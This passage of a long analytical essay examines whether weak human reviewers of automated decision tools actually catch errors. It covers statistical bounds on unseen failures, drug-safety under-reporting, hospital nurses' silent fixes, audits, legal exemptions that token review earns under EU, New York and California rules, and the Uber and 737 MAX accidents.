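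The rule of three assumes that the reviewer would notice every error. If a weak reviewer finds no errors in *n* claims, the rule limits only the rate of errors she would catch, so the agency has to divide by her detection rate, *d*, which gives 3/(*nd*). If she reviews 3,000 claims without finding a foster-care error, the unadjusted bound is one in 1,000. But if she would catch only 15% of these errors, they could affect up to one claim in 150. If she would catch none, her record doesn't limit the rate at all.

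A clean record also looks better than it is when the cases are related. In *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026), testers ran an AI agent repeatedly on 114 tasks. Counting each task once, they estimated an upper limit of 2.6% on how often the agent would break one particular rule. Treating every run as independent would have lowered that limit to 0.66%, which they call optimistic. The agency would make the same mistake if it treated its 3,000 claims as independent when most came from employees of two local firms that use the same payroll software.

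The agency also should not treat the upper limit as a forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that a deliberately cautious bound can backfire when people use it in later calculations. It recommends using whatever else is known about the likely rate, such as how often similar tools have made the error elsewhere.

The rule of three concerns one kind of event that hasn't happened. It would be more useful for the agency to know how often the tool will fail in ways nobody has recorded yet. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a method for this kind of problem while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. The Good–Turing estimate predicts how often new types will appear by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the number of observations.

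This works because we can treat any claim in the pile as if it came last. Its failure mode would then have been new only if no other claim in the pile shared it. The share of claims with a failure mode found nowhere else in the pile is therefore a reasonable guess at the chance that the next claim will reveal a new one.

In *Assurance in Software Testing*, Böhme (2018) applies this to software bugs, treating them like species in a rainforest, where ecologists estimate how many they haven't found. Suppose the caseworker has logged 12 failure modes in 5,000 claims, of which six appeared once and three appeared twice. Dividing the six that appeared once by the 5,000 claims gives an estimate that 0.12% of future claims, or about six of the next 5,000, will fail in some unrecorded way.

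Another formula from ecology estimates the number of undiscovered types by squaring the number seen once and dividing by double the number seen twice. Here that gives 36/6, or six more failure modes. According to one of Böhme's extrapolation formulas, reviewing another 5,000 claims should lower the chance of a new kind of failure from 0.12% to about 0.04% per claim.

These numbers are less precise than they look. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a general error bound for the Good–Turing estimate. With 5,000 cases and 95% confidence, the estimate is within about seven percentage points of the truth, a margin too wide to be useful when the estimate is 0.12%. The actual error will usually be much smaller, because the bound has to hold for any possible pattern of failures, but the agency can't be sure that it is smaller in this case.

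Checking the estimate every week and stopping when it looks good adds another source of error. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper bound that stays valid no matter how often testers check, and finds that this bound is also tighter than a simple Good–Turing bound when testers check only once.

Missed failures are a bigger problem than either of these. The agency can use the caseworker's log to estimate only how often she will catch a new kind of failure. If she notices 15% of every kind of failure, the true chance that the next claim fails in an unrecorded way is about 0.12%/0.15, or 0.8%. That would be 40 of the next 5,000 claims instead of six. The correction doesn't account for failures she can't see, because they never enter the log. Böhme makes the same point about software testing, where statistical guarantees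 cover only the kinds of bugs that the testing tools can recognise.

A caseworker who never notices anything would leave an empty log, and the Good–Turing estimate from that log would be zero, so worse reviewing makes the tool look safer.

One way around this is to count unfamiliar situations instead of errors. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts the Good–Turing idea to estimate how much of a system's use falls into conditions seen too rarely to judge its reliability. The housing agency could sort claims by household type and source of income, and it might find that it had seen only two claims from foster carers with part-time jobs. The caseworker wouldn't need to notice anything wrong with either claim. But the agency would have to choose categories that matter, and an unknown failure may depend on something nobody thought to categorise.

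### What drug safety shows

Medicine has relied on weak detection for decades. Drug trials before approval are often too short, too small and too limited in their range of patients to reveal every side effect, according to *Reporting patterns of adverse drug withdrawal events using individual case safety reports*. Regulators therefore collect reports of suspected reactions from everyday care after a drug goes on sale.

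Doctors report very few adverse drug reactions. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, combined 37 studies from 12 countries that compared reports with the reactions researchers found through intensive data collection. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported, and half of the studies had rates between 82% and 98%.

Even serious drug reactions usually went unreported. In general practice, the median share unreported was 80% for more serious reactions, compared with 95% for all reactions. In hospitals, it was still 95% for the more serious ones. According to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, Canadian doctors reported only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction.

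A 6% reporting rate can still be enough to reveal a rare reaction when millions of people take a drug. If a reaction affects one patient in 10,000, the discovery formula gives regulators a 95% chance of receiving at least one report after about 500,000 patients have taken the drug. On average, about 16 people will have suffered the reaction before the first report arrives.

There is evidence that such reports can lead to drug withdrawals. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, identified the best evidence available before each withdrawal. For 330 of the products (71%), this was case reports, which describe what happened to individual patients. For another 12% it was reasoning about mechanisms, often from animal studies, and for only 7% it was randomised trials or systematic reviews.

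The share of drug withdrawals that depended on case reports fell from 85% for drugs launched in the 1950s to 35% for those launched between 2000 and 2008, although the later group included only 26 withdrawn drugs. This fits the idea that weak detection matters most before better methods are in place.

Drugs often stayed on the market for years after the first report of the reaction that led to their withdrawal. For drugs launched after 1960, that report came a median of four years after launch, and the first withdrawal came a median of three years after the report. Across all 462 drugs, the gap between report and withdrawal was six years. Earlier first reports did not lead to faster action. Onakpoya and colleagues suggest that regulators had difficulty establishing whether the drug had caused the reaction. A developer who receives one odd claim from a caseworker is likely to have a similar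 problem.

The review includes only withdrawn drugs, so it can't show how many dangerous drugs stayed on sale because nobody reported the harm. It also doesn't show how often case reports led regulators to remove a safe drug. We can conclude that sparse reports sometimes reveal failures that testing missed, but we can't tell how reliably they do so.

Doctors also have an advantage over the caseworker because they see a sick patient, while she sees a letter that hasn't yet hurt anyone and may look normal. But they report a reaction only after the drug has caused harm. The drug evidence therefore supports weak detection in general, but it is little help in deciding whether the person detecting failures has to check the system's output before it reaches the public.

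### Reviewers who fix errors quietly

The agency learns from a caught error only if someone records it. The caseworker might correct the foster family's income, approve the claim and move on without telling anybody. That would help the family, but the tool would make the same mistake with the next one.

Tucker and Edmondson (2003), in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, found that nurses almost always did this. They analysed 239 hours of observation of 26 nurses at nine hospitals, most of which they had chosen for their reputation for excellent nursing. They saw 194 failures, of which 166 were problems such as missing supplies or information, and 28 were errors such as preparing a patient for an unnecessary procedure.

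For 93% of the problems, the nurses did what they needed to continue caring for the patient, but neither told anyone about the problem nor looked into its cause. One nurse who ran out of clean linen fetched some from another unit, which may have left that unit short. Tucker and Edmondson counted a response as going further if the nurse did anything at all to draw attention to the problem, and only 7% of responses met even this generous standard.

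They don't think the nurses were lazy or the problems difficult. The nurses took pride in coping alone, their shifts left no time for anything else, and 70% of those interviewed believed their manager expected them to handle such disruptions themselves. Some had stopped making suggestions because their suggestions never led to changes. Tucker told the Harvard Gazette (2002) that there was "no organizational mechanism to learn from these individual failures".

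If the caseworker reported her catches as rarely as the nurses did, the agency's chance of learning about the foster-care error within 20,000 claims would fall from 95% to 19%. Most of the nurses' problems were practical obstacles rather than wrong decisions, so their 7% reporting rate may not apply to people checking an AI tool. But the caseworker's conditions are little better than the nurses', since she has four minutes per claim and a manager who questions her overrides.

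Quiet fixes can also hide a failure from everyone else. If the wrong refusal had gone out, the family might have complained, and the complaint might have led someone to the fault. A caseworker who silently corrects 15% of these errors removes only 15% of the possible complaints, but one who silently corrects 80% could keep a bad tool looking good for years. Over time, her colleagues might learn to "always check the wages line for foster carers" and stop thinking of the error as a fault. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* warns of failures like this, which become a normal part of the workflow before anyone recognises them as hazards.

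The agency can largely solve this problem with software. Unlike a nurse who borrows linen, a caseworker who changes a recommendation leaves a record, as long as the system stores both the tool's version and hers. The developers can then search for clusters of overrides even if she never files a report. Researchers were able to reconstruct how the Allegheny call workers responded to wrong scores only because the county had kept this kind of data.

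Somebody still has to read the log, and many of the changes in it will be false overrides. A short note from the reviewer on why she changed a recommendation would help distinguish these from correct overrides, but writing it would take up some of her four minutes. Tucker and Edmondson found that managers heard about more problems when they were present on the unit, and they argue that staff will keep speaking up only if they see it lead to change. An agency could act on both findings without buying anything.

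### Whether an audit would teach as much

If the aim is to learn about failures, the agency may not need a reviewer in the path at all. It could send the letters out and have someone examine a sample of them afterwards. Suppose it takes the staff time it would have spent on reviewing 20,000 claims for four minutes each and uses it to audit 4,000 of them for 20 minutes each, with the payroll records open. The detection rates here are invented:

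| | Weak review of every claim | Audit of one claim in five |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | 1,333 hours | 1,333 hours |
| Detection rate | 15% | 80% |
| Chance of finding a failure that affects 1 in 1,000 claims | 95% | 96% |
| Chance if the failure shows only in payroll records | 0% | 96% |
| Wrong letters stopped, out of 20 expected | 3 | 0 |

The audit does as well as the reviewer on visible failures and far better on the foster-care error, which she cannot catch. It also creates no false overrides. However, the three letters she would have stopped go out, and the agency learns about problems later because auditors usually work in batches. If auditors caught only 30% of errors, their chance of discovery would fall to about 70%, so the comparison depends on their longer look being much better at catching errors.

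The drug evidence also supports audits. Hazell and Shakir could estimate under-reporting only because researchers had searched systematically and found many reactions that doctors never reported. But systematic searches cost more per patient, and regulators can't do them for everyone who takes a drug.

Complaints cost even less than audits and can draw on information that the agency lacks. The foster family, for example, knows that its allowance isn't a wage. But people complain only about errors that hurt them, and only if they understand what happened and can reach someone. A complaints office will therefore detect almost none of the errors in applicants' favour, such as overpayments or overlooked fraud.

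After-the-fact methods work best when the agency can undo the harm. Manheim and Homewood give the example of banks, which can reverse some fraudulent payments if they catch them in time. They add that these methods can prevent a failure from recurring and warn other organisations even when the original damage is permanent. However, organisations have reasons not to look hard for their own failures, and an audit is easy to postpone. A reviewer whose approval the software requires is harder to skip, though she can still approve without reading.

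So reviewing decisions before they take effect is useful mainly when an error would do serious harm before an audit could find it, or when the reviewer has information that never reaches the log, as the Allegheny workers did when they listened to the calls. If a family could lose its home within weeks of a wrong refusal, stopping three in 20 wrong refusals has some value. An agency whose tool only drafts appointment reminders would learn more from auditing them than from reviewing them before they are sent.

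The agency can also do both, and then the audit will show how well the caseworker catches real errors, which planted ones can't fully reveal. If auditors find 32 errors among 4,000 of the tool's original recommendations, and she had already stopped five of them, her detection rate is about 16%.

For this to work, the auditors have to examine the recommendations as they stood before she changed them. To learn how many errors reach families, they have to examine the letters that went out. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) sets a similar requirement for organisations that use expert evaluations to decide which AI answers to release without review. The experts have to evaluate the answers that the release rule would let through, because the organisation can't infer from a low error rate among other answers what its customers will receive.

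The 16% is probably too high, because errors that auditors can find are likely easier for her to find too. An error that neither can see won't appear in either count, and the agency may hear about it only from the families.

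## How can a token reviewer exempt a system from stronger legal rules?

So far the housing agency has been free to choose between a caseworker, an audit and a limit on the tool. In practice the law may push it towards the caseworker, because some rules on automated decisions stop applying once a person takes part. The exemption works like this:

1. Lawmakers worry about machines deciding people's cases alone, so they attach duties to those decisions, such as explaining them or letting people opt out.
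2. They define the decisions by the absence of a human.
3. An organisation puts someone between the tool and the decision.
4. The duties fall away. Unless the law says how good the review has to be, they fall away even if the reviewer catches nothing.

The exemption can apply even if nobody overestimates the reviewer, whereas most accounts of displacement require that somebody does. The agency's lawyers can know that the caseworker approves most of the tool's mistakes, and her presence will still save the agency the cost of complying with the stronger rules.

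### Europe's rule on "solely" automated decisions

The best-known rule of this kind is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) read this as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes the right. Organisations can make such decisions only when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent.

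Even then, an organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain safeguards, which according to the court include sound statistical procedures and measures to minimise errors. People can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

If the housing tool refused claims by itself, the agency would probably need a statute authorising this and setting out those safeguards. If the caseworker signs each refusal, and her signature counts as human involvement, Article 22 requires neither the statute nor the safeguards. The foster family also loses its Article 22 right to have a person look at the case, because the caseworker's four-minute review is treated as having met that need. The GDPR's general duties, such as keeping personal data accurate,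 apply either way.

The 2023 case shows how far a court will go to close this gap. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. When she asked for details, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but it kept the weighting secret and said its customers made the actual decisions. If that argument had succeeded, SCHUFA would have owed her no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not have given her one because lenders generally don't know how the scores work.

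The CJEU ruled that a credit score is an automated decision when it plays a "determining role" in whether a customer gets credit. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The CJEU read the rule broadly partly to prevent circumvention.

Having a human at the end of the process therefore doesn't always exempt a system from Article 22, and having a caseworker who approves nearly everything might not either. But the court relied on the separation between two companies, so its reasoning may not apply to a single agency that runs the tool and employs the reviewer. The court also didn't say how often a bank must depart from the score before the score stops being decisive.

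Regulators have addressed token review more directly. Green quotes 2018 guidance in which the EU's data protection authorities say oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and 2020 guidance in which the UK's Information Commissioner says rubber-stamping a decision doesn't take it outside Article 22. In both, the regulators also warn that decisions may count as solely automated when reviewers agree with a system too often.

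This last test could backfire. Suppose the tool gets 1% of 10,000 claims wrong, and the agency tells its caseworker to overturn 5% of recommendations to prove that she isn't rubber-stamping them. She will overturn 500, and since at most 100 of those can be errors, at least 400 will have been correct. The guidance, as Green describes it, sets no such quota. But an agency can't use a high rate of agreement to tell a careless reviewer from a careful one with an accurate tool. It could do so by planting errors among the recommendations and checking whether the reviewer catches them.

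### New York's missing audits

New York City's Local Law 144 covers hiring and promotion tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city interprets this to mean that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human's conclusion. An employer with such a tool must have an independent auditor test it every year for differences by sex, race and ethnicity, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates.

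On a literal reading, an employer could therefore score 5,000 applicants and tell its recruiters to give the score and the CV equal weight, without needing a bias audit. None of the three tests depends on whether the recruiters would notice a biased score. Lawmakers originally meant to cover most of these tools but changed the scope late in drafting, according to SHRM, an association of human resources professionals.

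For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the required documents. Only 18 had posted audit reports, and 13 had posted notices to candidates.

Wright and colleagues explain that the 95% of employers without a report weren't necessarily breaking the law, because employers have wide discretion over whether it covers them. An employer without a report might use no such tool, might give its tool too little weight for the law to apply, or might be ignoring the law. The researchers call this situation "null compliance".

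Lawyers may also consider breaking Local Law 144 less risky than publishing evidence for a discrimination lawsuit, according to researchers quoted in Consumer Reports' *New Research*. Nearly all the audits that employers posted reported impact ratios above 0.8. This ratio compares how often a tool selects members of one group with how often it selects members of the most favoured group, and a result below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. The high ratios could mean that employers withheld bad results or that the tools were fair.

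In December 2025 the State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's consumer and worker protection department had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper reports that the department reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. If all 17 were real and included the department's one, the department caught about 6% of the problems, so it was a weak reviewer too. It also received few complaints, since the city's hotline misrouted 75% of the auditors' test calls about these tools.

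Neither investigation counted the employers that use a hiring tool but consider themselves exempt from the law because a recruiter also has a say. The students looked for documents, and the Comptroller's staff looked at complaints and at bias audits that companies had already published. Even a count would not show whether those employers added the recruiter to avoid the audit or had always had one.

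Measuring displacement would require asking such employers when and why they involved a person, and whether they would otherwise have paid for a bias audit. The department has agreed to interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools where appropriate, which might answer some of these questions. The current evidence shows that the exemption is easy to claim and hard for outsiders to check, but it doesn't show how often employers use it.

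### California's conditions

California has gone further than New York in specifying what the human must do, while narrowing the range of systems its rules cover. In 2023 the California Privacy Protection Agency proposed covering any system that facilitated human decisions "in whole or in part", according to the National Law Review. A later version covered systems that replaced people or were a "key factor" in their decisions. The agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) still covered both kinds of system, and CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, objected that the draft exceeded the agency's legal authority.

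The version that the California Privacy Protection Agency's board adopted in July 2025 covers only technology whose output a business uses to make a decision without human involvement. The agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains that this definition focuses on a higher-risk use, is simpler for businesses and brings the rules closer to those elsewhere. The agency says it may revisit the definition. Its rules on risk assessments also no longer include language about evaluating the need for human involvement.

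For a person's involvement to count, Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology* reports, the reviewer must:

- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A business that uses the technology for significant decisions about things like loans, housing, jobs or healthcare has until January 1, 2027 to comply with the rules. It must notify people beforehand, let them opt out in many cases, and explain on request how the technology works and what it led to in their case. A business with a qualifying reviewer is exempt from all these duties.

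Some lawyers present a human reviewer as a substitute for other safeguards. Littler, a firm that advises employers, says they can remove their tools from the rules "entirely" through meaningful human involvement, though it concedes that the required degree may not be practical everywhere. Another article in the National Law Review describes the exception as a way to avoid "burdensome compliance activities", and expects fairly senior staff to do the reviewing. These articles don't show how many clients take the advice, and those who do may end up with better reviewers than they would otherwise have hired.

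The rules apply to businesses, so suppose the caseworker works for a large landlord that uses a similar tool to vet tenants. If she can't see the payroll records, the landlord would struggle to show that she reviewed the other relevant information. If she has the records but only four minutes and a disapproving manager, she might well qualify. The conditions cover her knowledge, what she reviews and her authority, but not how many errors she catches.

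This omission matters because the physicians in the heart-sound experiment would arguably have met all three conditions, yet they accepted about 42% of the AI's answers when all of them were wrong. California's definition should exclude a reviewer who clicks "approve" without looking, but it can exempt a business whose reviewer looks and misses the problem.

### Green's case against oversight policies

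Green's 2022 survey is the fullest statement of the view that oversight rules of this kind do harm. He sorted his 41 policies by what they ask of the human:

| Approach | Policies | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | Some human involvement |
| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | A person who is free to override the system |
| Require "meaningful" input | 7 | A person who can disagree, understands the system and weighs other information |

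Green argues that these policies have two flaws, the first being that people can't do what the policies expect of them. Even a nominal human reviewer technically satisfies a rule against solely automated decisions. A person already makes the final decision in most high-stakes uses of government algorithms, so the rule doesn't apply to them.

Discretion gives the human real power, but Green finds that people tend to use it badly. In several parts of the United States, judges frequently overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

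The seven policies that ask for meaningful input try to fix these problems, but none defines "meaningful" precisely. Green doubts that the measures they usually include would help. For example, explaining an algorithm's advice can make people trust it more even when it is wrong.

The second flaw Green identifies follows from the first. If reviewers don't prevent the harm, a policy that relies on them makes flawed algorithms look acceptable without making them safer. The policy gives officials and the public a false sense of security, and it lets the people who chose the system blame its operators when it fails.

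His main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested in the next two years. The Wisconsin Supreme Court worried that such scores contained errors and biases and that relying on them might violate due process. But it allowed judges to consider COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion and the score came with a list of concerns about the tool. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

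Green considers this reasoning circular, because there is no reason to use a score that can't change a sentence, and the court's worries still apply to one that can. He somewhat overstates the contradiction, since a score might make no difference to Loomis and still affect other defendants. But Green is right that telling judges scores may be biased doesn't show them which ones are wrong.

*Loomis* is good evidence that a human's presence can carry legal weight without proof that the human corrects errors. But we can't infer from the case what the court would have done if it had been unable to rely on the judge's discretion. The court might have banned COMPAS, demanded better testing, or found another reason to allow it.

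### Does a reviewer make an unfit system fit?

Green concludes that if the court would not have allowed COMPAS without human oversight, it had little evidence for allowing COMPAS with oversight. More generally, he thinks policymakers who don't trust an algorithm without frequent human overrides should improve it or stop using it.

This is too strong as a general rule. In the first housing example, the tool alone made 50 errors where the old procedure made 30, and weak review didn't bring the total down to 30. If the caseworker stopped half of the 50 errors and added two of her own, 27 would be left, and the tool would be acceptable by that standard. If she still added two, she would need to catch 44% of the tool's errors to match the old procedure. Whether the reviewer makes the system fit for use therefore depends on error and detection rates that somebody has to measure.

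Some outputs are also much easier to check than others. Few people would send out a machine-translated contract unread, but a competent translator can check each sentence against the original. Green argues that evaluating an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one. That is plausible for COMPAS, since a judge can't look up whether a defendant will be arrested within two years, but a caseworker with the payroll records can look up whether a payment was a wage. The inference is therefore stronger against tools that predict behaviour than against tools that summarise records.

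The argument against token review is strongest when the objection to a system has nothing to do with errors. Green gives the example of police facial recognition, which its critics consider an unjust form of surveillance even when it identifies the right person. A reviewer who caught every error wouldn't address that objection, and Green points out that her presence would make the system harder to oppose.

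Green also accepts that a person and an algorithm can work together where research shows that this improves decisions, but he rejects the assumption that it will. At launch, nobody has measured how well the caseworker catches this tool's mistakes, so his conclusion is a sensible default for an agency that wouldn't dare to run the tool alone. The agency could overturn that default with evidence that the caseworker's review improves decisions, but a signature on each letter doesn't show this.

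### Laws that add a reviewer to other duties

Green's criticism applies best to laws that let a reviewer replace other safeguards. Some laws require both, and the EU's AI Act is the leading example. The Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by their use. A tool that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits counts as high-risk even if a caseworker signs the decision letters.

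Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Other articles require developers to manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical documentation, and meet standards of accuracy and robustness. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The agency can't use the caseworker's oversight as a substitute for the other requirements.

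The Act also avoids the gap that Article 22 leaves for people like the foster family. Its right to an explanation covers significant decisions that an organisation makes "on the basis of the output" of most listed high-risk systems, so the family can ask what part the tool played even if a human signed the decision.

Human involvement still affects the Act's scope in one way. A listed system can avoid the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work or improves work a person has already finished. A developer might describe a decisive recommendation as mere preparation, but it has to document its reasons for claiming the exception and can't claim it for a system that profiles people.

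Article 14 is unusual in naming automation bias. It requires that overseers be able to remain aware of the possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output" of a system, particularly one that makes recommendations for people to act on. But awareness is a weak remedy. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to check the system. Article 14 also sets no minimum detection rate, so an agency could satisfy much of its wording by assigning a caseworker who knows about automation bias but still misses four out of five errors.

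A law that adds review to other duties can also create a false sense of security if inspectors check that a reviewer exists but neglect the harder questions about data and accuracy. But such a law does remove the exemption. Under the AI Act, the agency avoids no duties by overstating how good its caseworker is.

The high-risk duties, including Article 14, were due to apply to systems like the housing tool from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, an agency in the EU that launches a benefits tool is subject to Article 22, which it may be able to avoid by adding a caseworker. It is not yet subject to the high-risk duties, which would apply with or without a caseworker.

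## Do organisations and voters drop stronger controls once a human is in place?

Besides creating legal exemptions, a human reviewer can displace better controls in other ways. An engineer may leave out a safeguard because someone is watching, a colleague may check less carefully, or voters may stop asking for a limit on the system.

To show that human oversight displaced a stronger control, we need evidence that the control was available and that people would have used it without the human, not just that a human was present and the control was missing. Accident investigators can come close to showing this because they obtain design records and question the people involved. Their reports on accidents involving a self-driving car and an airliner show in unusual detail how engineers treat a human backstop.

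### A safety driver and the car's own brakes

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own automated driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the operator's account was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down towards where she had put her phone for about a third of the time the car was moving on public roads.

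Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It kept switching between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and each time the label changed it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing the road. Its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

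The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The standard braking avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, so the simulation may overstate how well the brakes work. But Thatcham Research in Britain also recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

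Uber and Volvo told investigators that Uber's self-driving system was incompatible with Volvo's automatic emergency braking. Their radars used the same frequencies, and the car's brake module had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Neither reason involves the operator, so it would be wrong to say that Uber switched off the automatic braking because it had a human in the car. But when Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, its engineers had changed the radar frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should take priority. Having an operator may have let Uber put off these fixes.

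The design of Uber's own braking shows the operator's role more clearly. When the system detected an emergency that called for very hard braking, it delayed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. It did not alert her when the delay began. If a collision was unavoidable after the delay, the system sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually instead of braking hard to reduce the impact. The NTSB calls the operator the "primary countermeasure" in an emergency.

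Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, which was a reasonable fear for a system under development. Without an operator, a developer with the same fear would have had to make the system more accurate, drive more slowly or stay off public roads. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and cut its top testing speed from 45 to 25 mph. It reported no increase in false alarms at that speed. Uber had therefore probably relied on the operator in place of a stronger control, although the false alarms were also a real obstacle.

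Uber had also cut back its human checks. Until autumn 2017, it put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to a single operator with a simpler tablet, which let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber made this change less than five months before the crash, while companies such as Cruise used two people.

| Safeguard | What Uber did | Reason it gave | Did the operator displace it? |
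|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo's emergency braking | Switched it off during automated driving | Radar interference and conflicting commands | Not directly, but she may have made the delay in fixing it tolerable |
| Uber's own hard braking | Held it back for a second and did not use it merely to soften a crash | False alarms | Probably in part |
| Second operator | Merged two jobs into one | A simpler tablet and more cars on the road | In part, since one person remained to watch the road |

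The remaining operator could have worked as a safeguard. The NTSB estimated that an attentive person would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash. But Uber had good reason to doubt that its operators were always attentive. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it had reviewed footage from in-car cameras and caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy. It retrained nine and dismissed nine, yet supervisors still rarely looked at the footage unless someone had reported a problem.

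Arizona also required less of developers when a person was in the car. An order issued 17 days before the crash required them to declare that a car with nobody inside could reach a safe condition after a failure, but it required no such declaration for Uber's staffed cars.

If Uber had removed its operators and changed nothing else, the cars would have been more dangerous. More plausibly, Uber would not have tested that system at 45 mph on public roads at all without an operator, because nobody could have defended the test. If so, the operator's largest effect was on whether the test went ahead.

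### How pilots entered the 737 MAX's safety assessment

The Boeing 737 MAX provides better evidence of displacement because the assumption about humans was part of a formal procedure. The aircraft's new software, MCAS, could automatically push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail. MCAS took readings from only one of the two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly. This happened on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

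Aircraft manufacturers classify possible failures by severity, and the class determines how much protection the design needs. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* lists the classes as minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. Boeing put an unintended MCAS activation in the "major" class for normal flight. It reasoned that pilots would readily notice the resulting movement, could hold the aircraft level with the controls, and would follow an existing checklist if the movement continued.

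Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, found that Boeing had assumed crews would respond correctly within three seconds. Because Boeing rated the failure as only "major", it did not have to give MCAS a second sensor input or carry out two detailed analyses that more severe ratings require. One of those analyses could have identified the reliance on a single sensor. KNKT concluded that a more severe rating should have led Boeing to avoid that reliance.

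The assumption about pilots therefore helped determine which engineering controls the aircraft needed. KNKT also notes that the probability analysis left out human error, even though it often counted the crew as a protection against failures. In the housing example's terms, the assessment set the pilots' detection rate, *d*, at 1.

An assessment that assumes flight crews always recover from a fault can miss a serious risk, even if crews usually do recover. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a sensor fault sets off the software once in 100,000 flights. If crews recover nine times in ten rather than every time, the fault causes one crash per million flights rather than none.

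Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser directly instead of simulating a faulty sensor, so the pilots did not get the other warnings that a faulty sensor would cause. On the real flights, the stall warning shook the control column while alerts showed that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The test therefore measured detection under much easier conditions than the accident crews faced.

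Boeing also had evidence that its assumption could be wrong. According to a 2020 report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator test took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unintended activation, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assumed a response within four seconds.

In practice, crews met the fault on three flights and recovered on one, the Lion Air flight before the first crash. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser. The captain later logged several warnings but not that the crew had used the cutout switches, so the next crew did not learn what had saved the aircraft. Three flights are too small a sample to estimate a detection rate, but one recovery in three is hard to reconcile with an assumption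 that crews are completely reliable.

Financial pressure is a competing explanation for the weak design. The House report says that Boeing was trying to cut costs and stay on schedule while competing with a new Airbus model, and it accuses the company of withholding information from regulators and pilots. Without the assumed pilot response, a company under that pressure might have looked for another way to justify a single sensor. But the assumption gave Boeing an accepted way to avoid the extra work. I expect a realistic estimate of pilot performance would have made the cheap design harder to justify, though regulators might still not have forced a change.

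Pilots are not weak reviewers in general, and nobody proposes removing them. They were weak against this fault because most did not know that MCAS existed. Boeing could have kept the pilots and still used a measured response time and added a second sensor input. Instead, it relied on an untested belief about what the pilots would do in place of the stronger control.

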